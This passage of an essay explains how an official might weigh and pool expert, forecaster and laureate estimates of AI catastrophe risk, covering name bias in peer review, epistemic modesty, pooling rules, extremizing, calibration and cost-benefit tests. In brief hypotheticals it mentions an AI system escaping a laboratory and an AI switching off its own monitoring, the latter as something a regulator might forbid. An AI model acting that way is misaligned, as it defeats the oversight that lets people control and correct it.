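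The philosopher David Coady has replied that even an uncritical follower may have used good judgment in choosing whom to follow. Suppose two gurus disagree, and each of 100 followers has a 55% chance of choosing the one who is right. If they choose separately and split 60 to 40, the odds that the more popular guru is right are about 55 to 1, even though no follower knows anything about the subject. But if they all rely on newspapers that call one guru a genius, their choices aren't separate and those odds don't apply.

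Experiments on peer review suggest that names have a strong pull even on specialists. In 2022, Jürgen Huber and colleagues published a study in which they invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper. Its real authors were Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known researcher at the start of his career. The experimenters varied which name the reviewers saw:

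- With only Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection.
- With no name, 48% did.
- With only Inoua's name, 65% did.

Kanu Okike and colleagues found a smaller effect in 2016 by sending an invented paper to reviewers for an orthopaedics journal. When the paper listed two famous surgeons as its authors, 87% of reviewers recommended accepting it, compared with 68% when it listed no authors.

The author's name changed many of these reviewers' verdicts, even though they had the whole paper in front of them. Giving the name some weight is defensible, since laureates' papers are probably better than average. Neither experiment tested open letters, but readers of a letter may well be easier to sway, because most letters contain hardly any evidence to weigh against the names. Armstrong and colleagues advise reading a prediction without its author's name. That works for a scientific paper, which still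 has its data, but the 2023 statement without its signatories is one sentence with no argument.

### What letters change

The organisers of the 2023 statement wanted to create "common knowledge" that many experts took the worst dangers of AI seriously, because they thought people found it difficult to speak about them. This was a more modest aim than proving that the risk is high. A belief is common knowledge when people hold it, know that others hold it, and know that the others know this too. A young researcher who is privately worried but afraid of looking foolish can then point to Hinton's name and speak. Letters can have this effect without giving any probabilities. An official may therefore hear many more warnings after a letter, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

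Less than two weeks after the statement appeared, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed steps towards governing AI globally and presented them as a response to it. "We must take those warnings seriously," he said. But he said the experts had declared AI an "existential threat to humanity on par with the risk of nuclear war". The signatories had asked for the two dangers to get similar priority, which is a different claim. Someone can think a danger is much less likely than nuclear war and still give it the same priority, because far fewer people are working on it or because more lives are at stake.

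Other letters have had less effect. The Decoder reports that the Future of Life Institute's early 2023 call for a six-month pause in advanced AI research made headlines but did not slow the industry. Nikita Gryazin, of the European Leadership Network, thinks the Rome Declaration's practical value depends on governments turning its principles into rules. On 29 July 2026, about two weeks after the declaration, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders warned that they might be close to automating AI research, and asked the US government to support international work on ways to control its pace. Their letter is better evidence than the laureates' about how close AI research is to being automated, because they can see how much of their own research AI already does.

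Signatures are much better evidence of values than of probabilities. The participants in Rome say that no machine should make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and an official can understand what they want without knowing how likely an accidental launch is. Mathematicians are also the right people to ask what they would lose if companies solved their problems, although they disagree about the answer. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicts that the medallists' objections "will not age well" because people's idea of mathematical understanding has changed many times.

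The Fellows' letter quickly got its subject discussed. Another 500 mathematicians endorsed it, and on 29 October 2026 the Royal Society held a meeting on mathematics in the age of AI. About 300 people attended at the society's London headquarters and another 700 joined online. Some of the talks were about number theory. Luckhurst doubts that the 42 Fellows had a conference in mind when they asked for the matter to be treated as an emergency.

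## How to combine the judgments

Suppose an official asks four people for the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. An AI researcher says 10%, a superforecaster 0.4%, a physics laureate 20% and an economist 1%. These answers are invented, but real estimates differ as widely. Unlike the signatories of an open letter, each person has given a number for the same harm and date, so the official can combine the answers. To do so, the official must choose how much weight to give each person and which pooling rule to use.

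### Four policies for weighting

The simplest policy is to defer to specialists. Gregory Lewis, a researcher on biological risks, argues for this in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) on the grounds that specialists usually have far more information than other people and have thought about it for longer. He compares them to an atomic clock and everyone else to a sundial. Someone who has read the clock learns nothing more about the time from the sundial. By the same reasoning, the laureate's 20% adds nothing once the AI researcher has given an estimate.

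But the official has to know who the specialist is. Lewis imagines someone in the early 1940s asking whether far more powerful explosives were coming. Experts on explosives would generally have said no, and physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. He suggests checking which group persuades the other, or which one a third party with access to both believes. The first check has not identified the specialist on AI, because the experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament argued for months and hardly changed each other's minds. The official's estimate therefore still depends on whether he defers to the AI researcher, at 10%, or the superforecaster, at 0.4%.

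Worried people are more likely to study AI risk, and some officials will want to discount the AI researcher for that reason. Lewis asks anyone who dismisses experts as biased, "How are you better?" The laureate may have the same bias and know less about AI.

Equal weighting makes sense when the official can't tell who is better placed to judge. In Lewis's example, Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. They are equally good at identifying trees and have told each other everything they noticed. Oliver, who knows nothing about trees, has no reason to favour either of them, so over many such trees he will do best by averaging their estimates, which gives 60% here. Averaging also helps because unrelated errors tend to cancel out. If ten people make such errors, their average is typically about a third as far from the truth as one person's guess.

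If the official has scores, weighting by measured performance is better in principle than weighting equally. It did better in most of the studies that Colson and Cooke cross-checked, and a critic can see where the weights came from. But only the superforecaster on this panel has a track record. Even if all four had one, the weights might not change the answer much, because accuracy on short-range questions was almost unrelated to estimates of long-run risk in the 2022 tournament.

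The official can also use outsiders' reasons and ignore their numbers. Suppose the laureate once investigated accidents at nuclear plants and tells the others that safeguards that look separate often fail together because the same tired people maintain them. The other three had not considered this, and they raise their estimates from 10, 0.4 and 1% to 12, 0.6 and 2%. Their average rises from 3.8% to 4.9%, so the laureate has changed the result even though the average never included the laureate's own 20%. This policy suits outsiders who have noticed something new but whose numbers are mostly based on what they have heard.

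Somebody still has to judge whether the reasons are good. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, recommends that readers assess both sides' arguments for themselves. But officials who lack expertise may pick the better writer. Lewis proposes a safer test. A person who thinks the experts have missed something can publish the argument and see whether the experts change their minds. If they barely do, the argument was probably weaker than it seemed.

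### The dispute over modesty

Lewis's advice to defer is part of a more general position called epistemic modesty. In its strong form, people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of one epistemic peer, someone equally well placed to judge the question. Suppose someone studies macroeconomics for a few months and comes to favour one school, while career economists remain divided. A neutral observer would learn almost nothing from the amateur's view, and Lewis argues that the amateur should be as unsure as the observer.

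Yudkowsky rejects this. He agrees that people should sometimes consider how reliable they and others are, but he wants them to spend most of their effort on the question itself. His main objection is that modest people ask how often people who trust their own methods turn out to be right, and ignore what they know about their particular methods. He compares this to wondering whether one is awake. People sleep about a third of the time, and dreamers often think they are awake. If that were all we had to go on, we should each put the chance that we are dreaming now at about a third, but being awake gives us other evidence.

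He also asks why modest people don't believe in God, since most people do. If they may overrule the majority there, they are already using their own judgment about when to defer. Lewis puts the chance that God exists at about 10%. He gives the billions of believers little weight because they did not reach their belief independently, and he discounts philosophers of religion because believers are more likely to choose that specialty. Lewis admits that such adjustments start to look like judging the question directly. Most philosophers who study disagreement also reject strong modesty, so a modest person apparently should too. Lewis proposes being modest about everything except modesty, a solution he calls inelegant.

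Forecasting records can settle part of the dispute. Lewis thinks even the best contrarians are wrong more often than right, although they beat chance. Yudkowsky says he would take modesty very seriously if he saw modest people outperform others. Forecasting tournaments come close to testing this. On ordinary questions their results support Lewis, since the median of everyone's forecasts in 2022 was much more accurate than a typical participant's forecasts.

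Yudkowsky defers to some people, and one of his examples shows how eminence can mislead. He and a colleague, Anna Salamon, disagreed about how to teach people to ignore sunk costs (money or effort they can't get back). He spent two months on a careful script, while she wanted to find volunteers and improvise. The script failed. Yudkowsky had the more impressive public record as a teacher of rationality, which he says was partly why he trusted his own judgment. An outsider would have backed him for the same reason. He has since been slower to disagree with her.

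An official with no view of their own is in Oliver's position, where the case for modesty is strongest, but Yudkowsky's objection still applies to how the official sets the weights. The official may know that the laureate read two books on AI last summer, or that the economist has never looked at the arguments. Such facts are evidence about their estimates, and equal weighting ignores them.

### Average, median and geometric mean of odds

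Three pooling rules are in common use:

- The average is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of people.
- The median is the middle probability, or halfway between the middle two.
- The geometric mean of odds turns each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds together and takes the nth root for n people. The result, o, becomes a probability again as o/(1 + o).

For the panel, they give:

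- Average: (10 + 0.4 + 20 + 1)/4 = 7.9%
- Median: (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5%
- Geometric mean of odds: the fourth root of 0.1111 × 0.00402 × 0.25 × 0.0101 is 0.0326, and 0.0326/1.0326 = 3.2%

If the official gives the laureate a quarter of the weight of each other member, the weights add up to 3.25 and the average becomes (10 + 0.4 + 0.25 × 20 + 1)/3.25 = 5.0%. For the geometric mean, the official raises the laureate's odds to the power of 0.25 before multiplying, then takes the 3.25th root. For the weighted median, the official adds up the weights from the lowest answer upward and takes the answer at which the sum reaches half the total.

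| Laureate's weight | Average | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the others | 7.9% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| A quarter | 5.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| None | 3.8% | 1.0% | 1.6% |

Switching from the average to the geometric mean divides the estimate by about 2.5, whereas cutting the laureate's weight to a quarter divides it by about 1.6. Even leaving the laureate out changes the result less than switching rules does. An official could therefore shift the estimate more by choosing a formula without much thought than by misjudging how far to discount a Nobel prize. The exception is the median, which falls from 5.5% to 1% when the laureate's weight drops, because nobody on this small panel gave an estimate between 1% and 10%.

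The average depends mostly on the highest answers. If the laureate had said 40%, the average would rise from 7.9% to 12.9%, while the geometric mean would rise only from 3.2% to 4.0%. The geometric mean is much more sensitive to very low answers. If the superforecaster had said 0.004% instead of 0.4%, the geometric mean would fall from 3.2% to 1.0%, and the average would barely move. This sensitivity is a serious weakness here, because few people can tell a 0.4% risk from a 0.004% risk, and the wording of a question can shift such answers enormously.

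The better rule depends on why people disagree. Suppose two engineers inspect a dam. One puts the chance that it fails tonight at 40% and the other at one in a billion. If one of them has misread a gauge, and nobody knows which, the chance of failure is about 20%, the average of their estimates. The geometric mean of odds gives about 1 in 39,000, and people who relied on it would stay below the dam overnight despite the danger. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a less extreme example, where one expert says 1%, another says 10%, and the listener doesn't know whom to trust. The average is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%.

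The geometric mean is more suitable when each person has some sound evidence and nobody has made a gross mistake. It also handles new evidence more consistently than the average. Suppose an AI system escapes from a laboratory, and all four panel members agree that this is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. Each of them multiplies their odds by four. Taking the geometric mean of their new odds gives a probability of 11.5%, and so does multiplying the old pooled odds by four. But averaging the four new estimates gives 21.6%, while updating the old average gives 25.4%.

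On forecasting platforms, the geometric mean of odds has tended to score a little better than the average, mostly on questions about ordinary events. The dispute about AI looks more like the dam example. The sceptics and worried experts who spent two months arguing in 2023 disagreed about how history works, and at least one of their views is probably badly wrong. That is a reason to prefer the average for AI catastrophe, which makes the weights on the highest estimates more important. If an official publishes all three results, readers can see how much the choice of method matters.

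The rule has to use odds because geometric means of probabilities for an event happening and not happening may not add up to 100%. Colson and Cooke give the example of two people who put the probability of an event at 1% and 99%, which have a geometric mean of about 10%. Their probabilities that the event won't happen are 99% and 1%, so the geometric mean is again about 10%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 50% for both.

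When experts give ranges, the official should average their whole probability distributions rather than the ends of the ranges. Suppose one expert puts the risk between 1 and 3% and another between 20 and 30%. Averaging the ends gives 10.5 to 16.5%, which contains no value that either expert thought likely. Averaging the distributions would leave two separate humps, one for each expert. Colson and Cooke report that ranges combined by averaging their ends failed a standard test of calibration in 18 of 33 studies.

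### Extremizing

Pooled forecasts are often too cautious. Suppose two officers each start out 50% sure that a suspect is guilty, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that is three times as likely if the suspect is guilty than if innocent. Each officer, knowing only their own piece, says 75%. All three pooling rules also give 75%. But together the two pieces make the odds of guilt 9 to 1, so the right answer is 90%.

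Extremizing corrects for this by pushing the pooled forecast away from 50%. The usual method raises the pooled odds to a power, a, that is greater than 1:

extremized odds = (pooled odds)ᵃ

In the detective's case, *a* should be 2, since 3² = 9. If both officers had found the same piece of evidence, *a* should be 1 and the 75% should stand. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) gives a mathematical argument that a small push away from 50% is more likely to help than to hurt when forecasters differ in how much they know. For forecasts of quantities, *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) shows that a similar adjustment beats simple averaging.

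Fifty per cent is often the wrong place to push away from. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) describes a region where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. The forecasters must have seen something that makes rain more likely than usual. Pushing away from 50% would lower the forecast towards 20%, when it should go up. A better formula pushes away from the base rate, which is how often such events usually happen:

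extremized odds = base odds × (pooled odds/base odds)ᵃ

For AI catastrophe, nobody knows the base rate. With a = 1.5, pushing the panel's 3.2% away from 50% gives 0.6%, while pushing it away from a base rate of 1% gives 5.5%, so the official's choice of starting point would determine the answer. The panel members may also have read the same books and reports, which would leave little separate evidence to combine, and any member who has already allowed for the others' views has made part of the adjustment. Extremizing is unsafe for a single estimate of catastrophe but reasonable for forecasts of AI test scores or spending, where the official can use past results to choose a.

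### People who have never been tested

Laureates who give interviews about AI have usually never answered a scored question on it, so any weight the official gives them is a guess. The official should at least know what that guess implies about a laureate's accuracy. If people's errors are unrelated and don't lean in one direction, the best weights are inversely proportional to the square of each person's typical error. Giving a laureate a quarter of the weight each other person gets therefore means assuming that the laureate's errors are typically about twice as large.

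The best way to replace that guess is to invite the laureate to answer calibration questions. Ten answers are too few to say much on their own, so the official can start from the record of similar people and adjust it as results come in:

estimated hit rate = (k × group's hit rate + own hits)/(k + number of questions)

A hit is a 90% range that contains the true answer, and k is the number of questions the group's record counts as. Suppose other physicists who took such tests had a hit rate of 60%, and the official sets k at 10, so the group's record counts as six hits in ten questions. If the laureate gets nine hits in ten questions, the estimate is (6 + 9)/20 = 75%. After another 30 questions and 27 hits, it is (6 + 36)/50 = 84%. The group's record matters less as the laureate answers more questions. The official should usually set k low, because experts on the same panel often differ widely.

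Choosing the comparison group takes judgment. The official could compare the laureate with other laureates, other physicists, or well-read people who follow AI. Scores exist more often for well-read people who follow AI than for laureates, and Tetlock's results suggest that it matters a good deal whether someone follows the subject.

If the laureate declines to take a test, the official can limit the question to the part the laureate knows. A physicist who has worked on arms control could estimate how often inspectors would catch a government hiding a forbidden AI project, and leave others to judge whether AI would turn on its makers. Lewis similarly suggests that when a question crosses fields, people can work out for themselves how its parts fit together but defer to the experts on each part. As he tells it, astronomers and rocket scientists once agreed on the acceleration space travel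 required, but astronomers had no special knowledge of whether anyone could build a rocket to produce it.

If none of this is possible, the official can publish the pooled estimate with and without the laureate. On this panel the averages are 7.9% and 3.8%, so readers would see that about half of the estimate comes from one person whom nobody has tested.

### Hinton's two estimates

The official also needs to know whether people have already adjusted their answers for what others think. Hinton's figure of more than 50%, for example, is his own view, while his 10 to 20% takes other people's views into account. Lewis calls the first kind of number a "credence by my lights" and the second a "credence all things considered". He recommends acting on the second but usually reporting the first, so that others can combine it with their own.

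Pooling estimates that people have already adjusted toward each other's counts some opinions more than once. In Lewis's example, a third person, Charlie, joins the dispute about the tree. Adam's own estimate is 80%, and Beatrice's and Charlie's are both 40%, so the average should be 53%. But suppose Beatrice has already moved halfway to Adam's estimate and says 60%. Charlie then averages 80, 60 and 40 and gets 60%, because Adam's estimate has been counted one and a half times.

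The same mistake can remove most of a worried expert's influence on the average. Suppose the AI researcher on the panel privately thinks the risk is 50%, and the others still say 0.4, 20 and 1%. The average of the four is 17.9%. If the researcher reports that average instead of 50%, an official who then averages the panel's answers gets 9.8%. The researcher's own view now has a sixteenth of the weight instead of a quarter, and each of the others has five sixteenths.

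The official should therefore pool Hinton's own estimate of more than 50%, provided the other panel members also give their own estimates. An official who consults only Hinton should use the 10 to 20%, which already takes some account of other people's views. Both figures are hard to use as they stand, because the higher one has no date and Hinton has changed his mind about timing. 凤凰网 reports that in September 2026 he told the BBC that he once thought a catastrophe might be 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20 years, and now perhaps ten or less. The official should ask Hinton for a new estimate for a stated harm and date before Hinton hears what the rest of the panel said.

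Treating either number as a forecast may also be a mistake. Huang complained that Hinton's 10 to 20% was "not grounded on science". According to Constantin, Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything specific and only meant that the risk was serious, adding that nobody would get on a bus if told it had a 10% chance of crashing.

### From a forecast to a decision

The bus example is about a decision, and it works just as well at 2%, since hardly anyone would board that bus either. Passengers lose little by waiting for the next one. Giving up or delaying advanced AI would mean losing far more, so a policymaker has to compare the risk with what would be lost by reducing it. A forecaster only has to estimate the risk as accurately as possible.

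A precaution is worth its cost, on a simple view, if

chance of catastrophe × share of the risk it removes × value of avoiding the catastrophe > cost

Suppose a government values avoiding the catastrophe at $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output. The measures and their effects are invented:

| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Benefit at 2% | Benefit at 8% | Worth it above |
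|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing of new models | $10 billion | 1% | $20 billion | $80 billion | 1% |
| Long pause in development | $2 trillion | 50% | $1 trillion | $4 trillion | 4% |
| Permanent ban | $10 trillion | 90% | $1.8 trillion | $7.2 trillion | 11% |

The government should require outside testing and reject the permanent ban whether the risk is 2% or 8%. Only the decision about the pause depends on the estimate. A pause is justified at the panel's average of 7.9% but not at its geometric mean of 3.2%, so the official has to defend the choice of pooling rule. If the decision is only about testing, the official doesn't need to settle how much weight to give the laureate first.

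The value of avoiding the catastrophe matters as much as its probability. If the government valued avoiding it at $1,000 trillion, perhaps because of future generations, the pause would be worthwhile at probabilities above 0.4% and the ban above 1.1%. All three measures would then be worthwhile at both 2% and 8%. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* takes a similar position, describing even a 5% chance of killing everyone as far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field of AI. Neither forecasting skill nor a Nobel prize qualifies someone to say which value is right.

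The spread of opinion also matters to a policymaker, and a single pooled number hides it. Suppose everyone on one panel says 5%, while half of another says 10% and the other half says practically zero. Both panels average 5%, and at that risk a pause is worth $2.5 trillion and costs $2 trillion, a gain of $0.5 trillion. Now suppose some research could quickly show which half of the second panel is right. The government would pause only if the worried half was right, gaining $3 trillion, and would otherwise save its money. Its average gain with the research would be $1.5 trillion, which is $1 trillion more than without it, so the government should pay up to $1 trillion for the research. The same research would be no use with the first panel, whose members already agree. In practice the research may not exist, since participants in the 2023 collaboration could find no question due to be settled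 by 2030 that would close much of the gap between them.

The official can also learn about the field from how much experts disagree. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!* argues that experts in a mature field don't disagree this much about how their machines work, and that such disagreement is not reassuring while companies keep building more powerful ones. This is a good argument against complacency but weaker evidence for a high risk estimate, because experts who don't understand a technology can overestimate its dangers as well as underestimate them.

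*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares five other industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and finds that each combines estimates of risk with fixed requirements for the events it considers unacceptable. For example, a regulator might forbid any AI system from being able to switch off its own monitoring, whatever the panel's estimate of the chance of disaster. For the estimates, the paper describes a system in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. It leaves the limits to policymakers. Estimates of 2% and 8% would both exceed a 1% limit, but only the 8% estimate would exceed a 5% limit.

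A policymaker also needs the people who will live with a decision to accept it as legitimate. They may reasonably object to a rule that depends on one anonymous expert who did well on a test, even if that expert's forecast is the most accurate available. Religious leaders and laureates can speak for values and interests that don't belong in a pooled probability, and the government should hear them on what level of risk is tolerable. An expert can likewise separate arguing for a view from setting policy by it. The economist Scott Sumner, whom Lewis quotes, argues publicly for his own view of monetary policy but thinks that anyone put in charge of policy should follow the consensus.

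The official should also choose the weights and the pooling rule before seeing the estimates. Methods that many people would consider reasonable give anything from 1% to 7.9% for the invented panel, so an official who chooses afterwards can reach almost any conclusion about the pause and present it as the experts' view.
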